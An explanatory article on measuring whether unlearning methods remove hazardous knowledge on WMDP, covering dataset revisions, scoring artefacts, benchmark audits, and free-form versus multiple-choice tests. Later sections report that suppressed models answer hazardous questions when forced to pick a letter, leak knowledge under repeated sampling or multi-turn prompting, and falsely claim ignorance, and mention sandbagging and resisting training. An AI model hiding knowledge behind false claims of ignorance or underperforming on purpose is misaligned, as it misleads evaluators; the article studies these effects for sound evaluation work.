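Li and colleagues published WMDP in March 2024 with 4,157 questions. They revised it twice within two months, according to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. On 8 March, they corrected the cybersecurity questions because of a problem with the random ordering of answer options. Such a problem can shift the score of a model that tends to choose one letter.

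The larger revision followed on 23 April. The team fixed formatting and text-encoding errors and removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long to process conveniently in batches. After hearing from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, it also removed biology questions that had too little potential for misuse.

| Subject | Early release | Revised release | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 (16%) |
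| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 (11%) |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 (1%) |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 (12%) |

The team put the revised WMDP files in every download location and asked users to download them again. A harness that fetches WMDP by name has used the revised questions ever since, but a research group with a saved copy may still be using the old ones. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists about 3,670 questions and a last update of 27 April 2024.

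Descriptions of both releases are still in circulation. In January 2026, the project page that Li and colleagues published through the Center for AI Safety still gave 4,157 questions, whereas their paper in the ICML proceedings gives 3,668. The revised paper contains results from both releases. Its main table uses the new release, but its chart of unlearning methods under many settings uses the early release and the early version of the unlearning method, so values from the chart are not directly comparable with values from the table.

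If a paper doesn't say how many questions it used, readers may be able to work out the number from its scores. O'Brien and colleagues reported a score of 52.79% for their unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio. That matches 672 correct answers in the 1,273-question release, but no whole number of correct answers in the 1,520-question release rounds to 52.79%. A single score could match the wrong release by coincidence, but several scores printed to two decimal places are usually enough to identify the right one.

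### One model, several published scores

Li and colleagues first reported a biology score of 65.5% for the unmodified Zephyr-7B model, then 63.7% in the revised paper. These scores correspond to about 996 correct answers out of 1,520 and 811 out of 1,273. If Zephyr answered the remaining questions the same way both times, it got about 185 of the 247 removed questions right, or 75%. That is plausible, because questions with little potential for misuse are likely to cover ordinary biology, on which a general model does better.

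The removed questions may not be the whole explanation. Zephyr's MMLU score also changed between the two versions, from 58.5% to 58.1%, although the revision of WMDP did not change MMLU, so something else in the setup probably changed.

A gap of 1.8 points in the starting score affects how strong a weak suppression method looks. Zephyr scored 59.5% after LLMU in both versions of the paper, but its starting score was lower in the second, so the reduction was 6.0 points in the first version and 4.2 in the second. Combining the starting score from the first version with the final score from the second would overstate LLMU's effect by more than 40%.

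The scoring rule matters far more than the release. After RMU, Zephyr scored 31.2% in Li and colleagues' test, which was scored by answer letter, but 14.6% in Doshi and Stickland's, which used written answers. Counting only the questions it answered raises the second score to 39.1%. Depending on which of the last two figures they saw, readers might conclude that RMU had made the model worse than a guesser or that much of its knowledge had survived.

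Tiny differences between published scores mean nothing. O'Brien and colleagues' paper and model card give three scores for the unfiltered model on the same 868 questions, 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55%, which correspond to 373, 375 and 378 correct answers. A few near-ties decided differently would be enough to produce this spread.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published the most systematic test of how much these choices matter. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total: two hosted models, four general models with downloadable weights and four models specialised in cybersecurity. They first followed each benchmark's own procedure as closely as they could, then repeated the tests in a common harness that applied the same settings wherever the task allowed.

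Berriche and colleagues scored eight models on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, by log-probability and by written answers. This comparison is directly relevant to the difference between lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect Evals. The table's last column gives each model's written-answer score in the common harness, averaged over the benchmark's five parts.

| Model | Log-probability | Written answers, benchmark's extraction rule | Written answers, common harness |
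|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Primus-Merged | 73.8% | 79.0% | 75.1% |
| Foundation-Sec | 74.4% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.1% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 84.2% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

For most models, the choice between log-probabilities and written answers makes little difference, with a median gap of 2.8 points between the first two columns. But Gemma-4 scores 40.9 points lower with written answers and Qwen3.6 scores 26.7 points higher, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other. The direction of Qwen3.6's gap also depends on the test. On 100 computer security questions from MMLU, it scored 80% by log-probability and 57% in writing.

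Gemma-4's low score in the second column can't be due to a lack of knowledge, because its written answers in the common harness scored as high as its log-probability answers. That harness used a different prompt and a language model to find the answer in each reply, so the original problem must have been the format.

GPT-OSS, whose knowledge nobody had tried to suppress, scored 26.7% by log-probability and 25.5% on written answers under the benchmark's own rule, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same model scored 84.7% in the common harness. GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the question may not indicate which answer it would reach. Two scoring methods can therefore agree on a score near chance and both be wrong about what a model knows. A developer testing suppression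 should first check that the unsuppressed model does well under the chosen method.

Several other failures in the audit had equally mundane causes:

- RedSage-Bench's official settings stop a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer, so it scored 0%. Without the stop rule, it scored 85.9%.
- SecEval allows five tokens per reply, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. The harness searched the error messages for answer letters and reported 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the score was 81.4%.
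- In one part of CTI-Bench, the average covers only replies in the required form. Gemma-4 produced two such replies to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions would have given 0.2%.
- CyberMetric's prompt contains the placeholder "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 often copied the placeholder instead of replacing the X, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions.

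Inspect Evals' WMDP prompt contains a similar placeholder. The prompt is worded differently and explains which letters may replace the placeholder, so it won't necessarily cause errors, but counting replies without a letter would be an easy precaution.

The common harness also changed the models' order, moving nine of the ten by at least three places on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4 was the exception, but only because the original ranking evidently uses its repaired SecEval score. With the 0.3% score from the official settings, it would have risen from last place to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was −0.47 on the 100 MMLU questions, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

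The selection of questions doesn't explain these shifts. Berriche and colleagues drew 5,000 random resamples of the questions and re-ranked the models on each one. Every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples.

But the audit overstates how much two competent evaluators would disagree. Several of the original procedures had faults, such as treating an error message as an answer, and fixing these caused some of the reordering. Berriche and colleagues also had to make debatable choices in their own harness, such as giving no partial credit.

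The audit didn't include WMDP, and Berriche and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their findings apply to other subjects, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to WMDP. But the mechanical faults depend on the software and how the model responds, and have little to do with cybersecurity, so a WMDP run with written answers could have the same faults. Suppressed models may be even more susceptible. When a model answers only 37% of the questions, as Zephyr did after RMU in Doshi and Stickland's test, its score depends mostly on how missing answers are scored.

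### Two setups that nearly reversed a ranking

The audit mixed sensible choices with broken ones, but in an October 2026 study, Qian and colleagues got contradictory rankings from two setups that used only standard options. They scored six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters that differ only in their training text, to see which text ranked highest under each setup.

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
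|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | Answer-text scoring | Letter scoring |
| Adjustment of log-likelihoods | None | Per character |
| Measure | Accuracy | Probability of the correct option |
| Rescaling of each task's scores | Chance level set to 0 | Distance from the average of all models, in standard deviations |
| Averaging | Over categories of tasks | Over tasks |

The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first under Setup A and last under Setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text rose from the bottom to the top. Qian and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of −0.6 between the two rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Six models form 15 pairs, so if there were no ties, the two setups agreed on three pairs and disagreed on twelve.

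The setups differ in five choices, so we can't tell which one caused the reversal. The per-character adjustment can't have contributed much, because the answer letters are all the same length. The question format is a more likely cause. Models of this size have barely learned to answer with a letter, and letter scoring was the least informative format in Qian and colleagues' wider comparison. Setup B may therefore have ranked the models partly by noise or by their skill with the format.

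This study didn't use WMDP or suppressed models either, so −0.6 doesn't estimate how much two WMDP rankings would disagree. The result is still a reason to distrust rankings of models that all score near chance. Successful suppression puts models in that range, where a slight difference in skill with the question format can affect scores more than any difference in knowledge.

Qian and colleagues also compared setups with one prompt per task to setups with several. The single-prompt setups won only 37% of their comparisons on the small models and 35% on the larger ones. It made little difference whether evaluators averaged the results over the prompts or took the best one.

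### Training on the test questions

Scores from the same harness still may not be comparable if one suppression method used the test questions in training. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of RMU's training, but they are public, so other researchers can train on them directly.

Suppose the developer of the baking model trains it to give wrong answers to the 100 test questions. It learns to answer "salt" when asked what makes dough rise, and its score drops sharply. A user who asks why loaves get bigger before baking may still get a full explanation of yeast. The low score then shows only that the model learned 100 wrong answers. Reaching the same score with a method that never used the questions would be much harder.

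The test can also influence training in less obvious ways. The biology forget corpus includes the papers the questions were based on. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected documents from GitHub and kept the passages most relevant to WMDP. Both corpora are therefore closer to the test than an independent sample of hazardous text would be. This doesn't make comparisons between methods unfair if they all use the same corpora, but every method may look more effective on WMDP than it would on other questions.

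Researchers also try many settings and keep the one with the best results. If 50 versions of a model all guessed independently on WMDP-Bio, the lowest of their scores would on average be about 2.7 points below chance. A difference of that size between a heavily tuned method and an untuned competitor is therefore weak evidence that the tuned method is better.

Splitting the questions solves both problems. Li and colleagues did this with linear probes, training on half of the questions and testing on the other half. A suppression study can use one half for training or tuning and report the score on the other. If accuracy falls to 25% on the first half but only to 45% on the second, most of the suppression was specific to the questions used. Questions based on the same scientific paper should go into the same half, because otherwise the training half can reveal answers to questions in the test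 half.

### Scores merged into one number

A suppression method should lower a model's WMDP score and preserve its MMLU score. A researcher may want to combine the two scores into one number to rank methods, but reasonable formulas can rank the same results differently. The table applies three such formulas to the results that Li and colleagues published for RMU on three models. The first averages the MMLU score and 100 minus the WMDP-Bio score. The second divides the WMDP-Bio points removed by the MMLU points lost. The third multiplies the share of the above-chance WMDP-Bio score that RMU removed by the share of the above-chance MMLU score that the model kept.

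| Model after RMU | Average | Points removed per point lost | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.0 | 32.5 | 81% |
| Yi-34B | **70.0** | 22.3 | **85%** |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.6 | **37.1** | 80% |

The same underlying scores produce different rankings under the three formulas. Yi comes first under two of them and last under the other, while Mixtral comes second, first and last, respectively.

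Each formula also has a weakness. The average is higher for models that were good at MMLU to begin with. Zephyr averages 47.2 before any suppression and 45.3 after SSD, so the unmodified model scores higher even though SSD lowered its biology score by 13.5 points. The second formula divides by the MMLU loss, which is very small. Zephyr lost 1.0 point, and if the true loss were 0.5, its result would double from 32.5 to 65.

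Rescaling can also make a merged score depend on other models. In Qian and colleagues' Setup B, a model's result on each task is its distance from the average of all the models compared. Adding one very weak model would lower the average and widen the spread, changing the other models' results. These scores can therefore be interpreted only relative to the set of models in that paper.

Merged scores are safest as a supplement to separate WMDP and MMLU scores, which readers can combine using any formula they like.

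### A procedure for a fair comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new suppression method works better than RMU. These steps remove most of the obstacles:

1. Use the same release of WMDP for every model, keep a copy of the file and state the number of questions. If some questions are left out, publish the list.
2. Run the unsuppressed model in the same harness instead of copying its score from a paper. If the result is far from the published one, find out why before testing anything else.
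3. Run the competing method in that harness too, on the same starting model.
4. Save the exact text that each model received, including any chat template, along with the versions of the harness and the task. For a hosted model, note its full identifier and the date.
5. Save every reply or the probabilities of all four letters, and report how many replies had no usable answer.
6. Use several prompts and at least two scoring rules, chosen before the results are known.
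7. Compare the models question by question.

Saving the replies lets evaluators change the extraction rule or the average later without running the models again. Berriche and colleagues distinguish this re-scoring from tests that need new replies. Any change in the score after re-scoring must come from the rule, since the replies are fixed, but the effect of a new prompt is harder to trace because the replies change too.

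The last step makes use of the fact that both runs contain the same questions. Some questions are easy for almost any model and others are hard for all of them. This contributes to the uncertainty of each score, but largely cancels out of the difference between them. Only questions that one run got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If $n_1$ questions are right only under run 1 and $n_2$ only under run 2, out of $N$ in total, then the difference $d$ and its standard error are

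$$d = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{N}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{n_1 + n_2 - \frac{(n_1 - n_2)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose that, of the 1,273 biology questions, 140 are right only in run 1 and 100 only in run 2. The difference in accuracy is $40/1273$, or 3.1 percentage points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{240 - 1.26}/1273$, or 1.2 points. The difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 5.5 points. Run 1 probably does better on questions of this kind, though the advantage could be very small.

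Someone who saw only the two overall scores might reach a different conclusion. Suppose both runs also got the same 460 questions right, so that run 1 scored 47.1% and run 2 scored 44.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the 3.1-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

The same difference can come from runs that disagree on many more questions. If 340 questions were answered correctly only in run 1 and 300 only in run 2, the difference would still be 3.1 points, but its standard error would be 2.0. Published averages don't distinguish these cases, so researchers should release the result for every question.

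Pairing helps little if both models are guessing. When two models guess independently, their correct answers overlap only by chance, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.7 points with or without pairing. To show that one thoroughly suppressed model scores lower than another, a researcher would need a gap of more than 3 points or a longer test.

Counting changed answers is useful even when the difference in scores is obvious. Berriche and colleagues ran Primus-Merged on the 500 questions of CyberMetric twice, once always taking the most probable token and once with the random sampling described in the benchmark's paper. The score rose from 17.2% to 57.2%, a net gain of 200 correct answers. In total, 274 questions changed between right and wrong, so 237 went from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. The main change was that the model had started to reply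 in the required format, so there is reason to read some of the changed replies before concluding that a model knows more.

The formula treats the questions as independent. If several come from the same scientific paper, a researcher can instead draw whole groups of related questions at random, thousands of times, and recompute the difference for each draw. Each draw must be the same for all models, as in Berriche and colleagues' resampling. The spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on the particular questions in the test. It doesn't show the effect of the prompt, which the researcher has to vary separately.

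## Free-form answers

People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from. A free-form test removes the options from a benchmark question and sorts the replies into categories such as right, wrong, refusal and nonsense. A person or program has to classify each reply, which introduces errors that letter scoring avoids.

### Refused in free form, answered by letter

The most detailed comparison of the two formats on WMDP is a preprint by Epifantsev and colleagues, who removed the options from all 3,668 questions. Without the options, 830 questions (23%) needed rewording. For example, "Which of the following gases makes dough rise?" became "What gas makes dough rise?". The share was highest in chemistry, at 43%.

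The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B each free-form question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times, with random sampling. A program then searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". It found refusals in 3,713 of Llama's 36,680 replies (10.1%) and in 375 of Qwen's 29,344 (1.3%). The researchers sorted the questions into three groups for Llama: never refused, refused one to five times, and refused six or more times. Qwen refused so rarely that they only separated its questions into those with and without refusals.

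For the multiple-choice version, the researchers told the models to output only a letter and recorded the most probable next token in the whole vocabulary. This procedure can detect a refusal, whereas ordinary letter scoring can't because it compares only the four letters. Almost no refusals appeared, even on the questions that Llama mostly refused in free form. The scoring rule therefore can't be the only reason refusals are missing from letter scores, because the models themselves stopped refusing in this format.

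The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between how often a model refused a question and whether it chose the right letter. This counts against the idea that the models refuse mainly when they don't know the answer. But they checked the free-form replies only for refusal, not correctness. Their results don't show how often Llama would have written a correct answer if it hadn't refused, and recognising the right option takes less knowledge than writing it.

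Adding answer options to a question does not by itself stop Llama from refusing. The researchers varied the multiple-choice prompt on 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in free form but answered correctly by letter. Without an instruction to reply with only a letter, the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as nearly all of Llama's refusals do, was about 0.5. With the instruction, that probability fell to about 0.05, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75, partly because the researchers had picked questions that Llama got right. Three wordings of the instruction had the same effect.

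Refusals can thus disappear from a multiple-choice test in two ways. A harness like Inspect Evals, whose prompt specifies a fixed reply format, may stop the model from refusing. Li and colleagues' prompt specifies no format, so a model may still be inclined to refuse, but their scoring rule does not count refusals.

Epifantsev and colleagues cite two studies that found similar effects. Chen and colleagues found that 14 models broke their safety rules more often when harmful requests came as forced choices. Gringras reports that safety scores shifted by 5 to 20 percentage points between forced-choice and free-form answers. Neither study tested hazardous knowledge on WMDP.

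### The letter and the refusal inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, which takes the internal activity at each layer and estimates what token the model would output next if processing stopped there.

With a multiple-choice prompt, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of a refusal stayed close to zero throughout. With a free-form prompt, the refusal built up gradually from about layer 11 in Llama and was much stronger for the questions Llama usually refused.

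The researchers also measured how closely the model's activity resembled its activity during refusals. They took a separate set of prompts, some refused and some not, and subtracted one average from the other at each layer $\ell$:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \text{mean activity on refused prompts} - \text{mean activity on answered prompts}.$$

This difference is the refusal direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the activity on a new prompt lines up with it. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

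| Prompt given to Llama, layer 11 | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, free form | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

By this measure, Llama processes a hazardous multiple-choice question much like a harmless prompt. Removing the refusal direction from its activations hardly changed the letter probabilities, so the direction seems to encode the tendency to refuse rather than the answer. Even in free form, the WMDP questions were only about a third as similar to the refusal direction as plainly harmful prompts were. The direction came from other kinds of harmful requests, so it may fit technical biology questions poorly.

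The researchers tested whether choosing a letter actively blocks refusal by switching off the ten attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The paper fairly calls this causal evidence, but the effect is small. Llama would still have answered with a letter nearly every time, so these heads explain only part of the missing refusals.

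The results for Qwen are much weaker. Its similarities to the refusal direction were all near zero, only 67 refused questions were available for the comparison, and refusal didn't return when the researchers switched off the corresponding heads. The behaviour appeared in both models, but the evidence for the explanation comes largely from one model with 8 billion parameters.

### Which format tests knowledge better

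Forced-choice scoring ignores refusals, which makes it a poor test of behaviour but arguably a better test of knowledge. A free-form score of 4% could come from a model that knows nothing or from one that refuses 95% of the questions. If the model was refusing and the developer published its weights because of the low score, others could train away the refusals and recover all the hazardous knowledge.

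But a correct free-form answer is better evidence of knowledge than a correct letter. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model that knows a fact about baking picks the right letter 95% of the time and writes the right answer 60% of the time, while a model that doesn't know it gets 25% and 2%. The table shows how strongly each result suggests that the model knows the fact or that it doesn't.

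| Result | Ratio of the two probabilities | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Right letter | 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8 | Knowledge |
| Right free-form answer | 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 | Knowledge |
| Wrong letter | 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 | Ignorance |
| No right free-form answer | 0.98 / 0.40 = 2.5 | Ignorance |

With these numbers, free-form questions give stronger evidence that knowledge is present, while multiple-choice letters give stronger evidence that it's absent. If a model that has the knowledge also refuses nine times out of ten, it writes a right answer only 6% of the time. The last ratio then drops to 0.98 / 0.94, or about 1.04, so a missing answer is almost no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

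Scoring by answer letter assumes that a knowledgeable model nearly always picks the right one. Suppression can break that assumption, as it did for Model K, which knew about baking but always chose A. *Leak@k* points out that a model can also choose the wrong option and still reveal the hazardous information in its explanation. Forced choice is therefore the better test of knowledge for a model that merely refuses, but not necessarily for one whose internal activity someone has deliberately disrupted.

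### Separating wrong answers from refusals

A free-form test is much more informative if it records refusals and wrong answers separately. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) did this in *Mark, Don't Erase* for several kinds of suppression on Qwen2.5-14B. Their own method, token inoculation, deliberately keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model. They insert a special token before hazardous sentences during further training, then teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them otherwise. The method is meant for hosted models, where the provider controls the token.

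A language model compared each free-form reply with the text of the correct option and marked it correct, incorrect or refused. Three language models then judged separately whether the reply contained operational detail, such as procedures, quantities or materials, that could contribute to a biological hazard. The last column gives the share of replies that at least one of the three flagged.

| Model | Multiple choice: correct | Free form: correct | Free form: refused | Free form: incorrect | Free form: flagged as operational |
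|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.2% | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% |
| NPO | 44.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 16.9% |

Lee and colleagues scored the multiple-choice column from generated text, not log-likelihoods. They let the model write up to 64 tokens, checked for refusal phrases and then looked for a letter. A refusal counts as wrong, which is how refusal training could score 1.9%, far below chance. They also retrained the token-inoculation and refusal models for the free-form test, so only the unmodified model, RMU and NPO can be compared across the two formats without new training. Even for these three, the multiple-choice figures average three training runs, while the free-form figures come from one.

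The unmodified model's score fell by 36.5 points without the options. Correcting for guessing lowers its multiple-choice score only from 79.2% to about 72%, so guessing explains only part of the drop. The rest probably comes from cues in the options, knowledge that is enough to recognise an answer but not to produce it, and questions that have several good answers when no options are given.

NPO seems to leave about twice as many correct answers as RMU when models answer by letter, but less than a third as many when they answer in free form. NPO also cut correct free-form answers on MMLU's harmless virology questions from 34.3% to 5.4%, compared with 24.7% under RMU, so its low score on hazardous questions reflects wider damage. The NPO runs varied a good deal, and the run tested in free form may have had a letter score far from the average.

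Measuring accuracy only on replies that aren't refusals helps distinguish withheld knowledge from lost knowledge. The unmodified model was right in 43% of the answers it attempted, the token-inoculation model in 44%, RMU in 8% and NPO in 2.5%. This comparison is limited because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier or less hazardous than the rest, and there are only about 150 of them here.

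Token inoculation also provides a direct check for hidden knowledge, because the researchers can insert the token. In a multiple-choice test with the chat template, the model refused 86.3% of the questions and answered 10.1% correctly without the token. With the token, it refused none and answered 80.4% correctly, so it had the knowledge even when it scored 10.1%.

This result is also an exception to the finding by Epifantsev and colleagues that models stop refusing when given answer options. The token-inoculation model kept refusing, perhaps because its training included refusals of multiple-choice questions, or because the prompt didn't require it to answer with only a letter.

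Merging the marks into one score would hide most of these differences. Lee and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept, which is low if either share is low. On free-form answers, refusal training scores 0.760 and RMU scores 0.759. But the refusal-trained model refuses 94.7% of the hazardous questions and 48.2% of the harmless virology questions, while the RMU model refuses almost nothing and gives wrong answers instead. A student asking about virology would often get no help from the refusal-trained model, and would often get a false answer with no warning from the RMU model.

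### Errors in automatic marking

Every figure in these studies depends on a program that recognises refusals, a language model that acts as judge, or both. Gu, Du and colleagues checked their phrase detector against GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 replies from models suppressed with four methods. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with 87.6% of the detector's refusal labels (precision). The detector found 90.6% of the replies GPT-4.1-mini called refusals (recall) and flagged 2.3% of the others. These figures measure agreement between two automatic methods, which could both make the same mistake.

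Errors of this size matter most when refusals are rare. If $r$ is the true refusal rate, $R$ the recall and $f$ the share of other replies that the detector wrongly flags, then the observed rate $o$ is

$$o = rR + (1-r)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{o - f}{R - f}.$$

Corrected for scoring errors, an observed refusal rate of 63.4% corresponds to a true rate of about 69%. A model that never refused would still show a rate of 2.3%. Gu, Du and colleagues report refusal rates of 1.85% for the original model and 1.36% for RMU, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every model, which is doubtful when one model writes clear sentences and another produces odd strings of tokens.

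Marking an answer as correct is harder. A strict judge may reject "gas from the yeast" where the official answer is "carbon dioxide", while a lenient one accepts it. A judge can also wrongly accept a list of possibilities because it contains the right term. Such errors matter less when comparing a model with its unmodified version, provided the judge makes them equally often for both models. Lee and colleagues used a single model to mark correctness, the same one that had rewritten the answers for their free-form training data. In describing the marking, they mention no check by human experts.

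Hazard is the least certain judgement. In a preliminary step, the three judges rated the correct option of each WMDP-Bio question as if it were a model's answer. At least one judge rated the answer operational for 297 questions, at least two did for 142, and all three did for 77. The number of questions counted as especially hazardous therefore varies almost fourfold with the rule for combining the judges' ratings.

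Counting a reply as soon as one judge flags it makes the test more sensitive but also increases false alarms. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, independently of the others, about 14% would get at least one flag, which is close to the rates for RMU and NPO in the table. False alarms can't fully explain the results, though, because on the 142 more hazardous questions the judges flagged 38.7% of RMU's replies and 39.4% of NPO's. They flagged 8.5% of the token-inoculation model's replies, and its rate was also far lower than the others' on the sets of 297 and 77 questions.

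The hazard judges saw the question and the reply but not the official answer, so a flagged reply may be false. NPO answered only one of the 142 questions correctly (0.7%), yet the judges flagged more than 50 of its replies. A reply can specify a procedure, a time and a temperature and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that an incorrect answer can still carry useful hazardous information, and a reply may well get the main fact wrong and a secondary detail right. The hazard labels can't distinguish such replies from confident nonsense. Experts would have to check the details in a sample of flagged replies to tell them apart.

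### Admitting ignorance or inventing an answer

After successful unlearning, a model no longer has the answer, and an honest reply would say so. Gu, Du and colleagues gave suppressed models about 1,200 WMDP-Bio questions without the answer options and counted how often the replies were refusals or admissions of not knowing. RMU models almost never gave such replies and tended to make up an answer, while models trained by gradient ascent often repeated rare or meaningless tokens. Refusal rates were low in both groups, and an explicit instruction to decline when unsure didn't raise them much.

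An invented answer may waste an attacker's time, but it also misleads a student or doctor who asks a legitimate question in the same subject. Invented answers also make the model harder to evaluate, because a judge has to decide whether each plausible reply is wrong.

The opposite failure is to claim ignorance while still having the knowledge. One method in the study trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted subject. The resulting model often gave that reply in free-form answers but still scored well when choosing among lettered options. Its low free-form score is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and its claims of ignorance are false. The phrase detector can't distinguish these claims from open refusals because it puts "I don't know" and "I can't answer" in the same category.

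To test whether an admission of ignorance was stable, the researchers followed each refusal with a yes-or-no question asking whether the model was really sure that it didn't know. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model refused at first, and the share on which it also confirmed that it didn't know. The last column comes from the separate multiple-choice test with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

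| Model | Refused at first | Kept to it | Chose "I don't know" from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 3.30% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 8.79% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% | 19.26% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 7.18% |

ReVa, the researchers' own method, trains the RMU model further, replacing RMU's random direction with one typical of refusals. After ReVa, the model maintained about three quarters of its refusals when asked the second question, compared with about two fifths after ordinary "I don't know" training.

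A model that fails the second question has changed its position but hasn't disclosed anything. The yes-or-no wording is also ambiguous, because "no" can mean "no, I'm not sure" or "no, I don't know". The result measures consistency, not the rate of recovered knowledge.

The last column shows another gap between the formats. The ReVa model professed ignorance on 61% of the questions in free form but picked "I don't know" from a list only 7% of the time. If it recognised that it didn't know, it should have picked that option more often. More likely, ReVa taught it to write a certain kind of reply that doesn't carry over to a choice among letters, much as refusals don't. A model that underperformed deliberately could also profess ignorance with perfect consistency. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which includes WMDP among its tasks, addresses the related question of whether models can learn to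 resist reinforcement learning.

### Asking more than once

Most free-form tests take one reply per question, often generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. But a user can ask again and get a different reply. If a model refuses a question 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, it has a 0.6% chance of refusing ten times in a row. In the study by Epifantsev and colleagues, the questions that Llama "mostly refused" include some that it attempted four times out of ten.

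*Leak@k* measures this with the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ replies. To estimate it, the researchers generate $n$ replies, with $n$ at least as large as $k$. If $c$ of them reveal the answer and each reply simply counts as revealing or not, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ replies contains at least one of the $c$. Suppose a model that should have forgotten baking explains the role of yeast in 2 of 200 replies. A test with one reply would find this 1% of the time, but a test with 64 replies would find it 54% of the time.

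The researchers applied this to WMDP-Bio questions without answer options, using 200 replies per question and a language model as judge. Replies from a Zephyr model suppressed with RMU revealed almost nothing when sampling stayed close to the most probable tokens. When the researchers sampled more freely, the replies revealed more as their number grew. The NPO model produced gibberish, and its score stayed at zero.

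Some of the increase could come from lucky guesses. *Leak@k* includes a control for this on another benchmark, TOFU, which has questions about invented authors. A model trained without any information on those authors scored 0.169 with one reply and 0.622 with 128. The NPO model scored 0.206 and 0.745. The gap between them grew from about 0.04 to 0.12, so the NPO model probably retained some knowledge, but most of the increase would have happened without it. The WMDP test had no such control. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could provide one, since their training data excluded most of the relevant documents.

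Repeated sampling is even harder to interpret when the model picks from a list. Random guessing among four options will hit the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a score that rises with more attempts is not evidence of knowledge.

The judge also has an advantage over an attacker, because it has the official answer and can use it to spot a match among 128 replies. An attacker would have to work out which reply to believe, which is easy if the right answer is the most common one or is simple to check, and hard otherwise. A high score after many attempts therefore shows that the model can produce the information, but overstates how useful it would be to someone who doesn't already have it.

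Users can also continue a conversation after the model's first answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this on WMDP-Bio, though only with multiple-choice questions. In one test, they asked the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. In another, they told the model when its answer was wrong and had it choose again from the remaining options. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the chance level for each test and the model's ordinary MMLU score.

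| Model | First answer (chance 25%) | After reconsidering (chance 25%) | Second choice after a wrong answer (chance 33%) | MMLU (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.93% | 65.51% | 48.93% | 57.36% |
| NPO, with training on text to keep | 25.37% | 52.79% | 60.95% | 29.97% |
| RMU | 26.87% | 26.79% | 36.84% | 55.22% |

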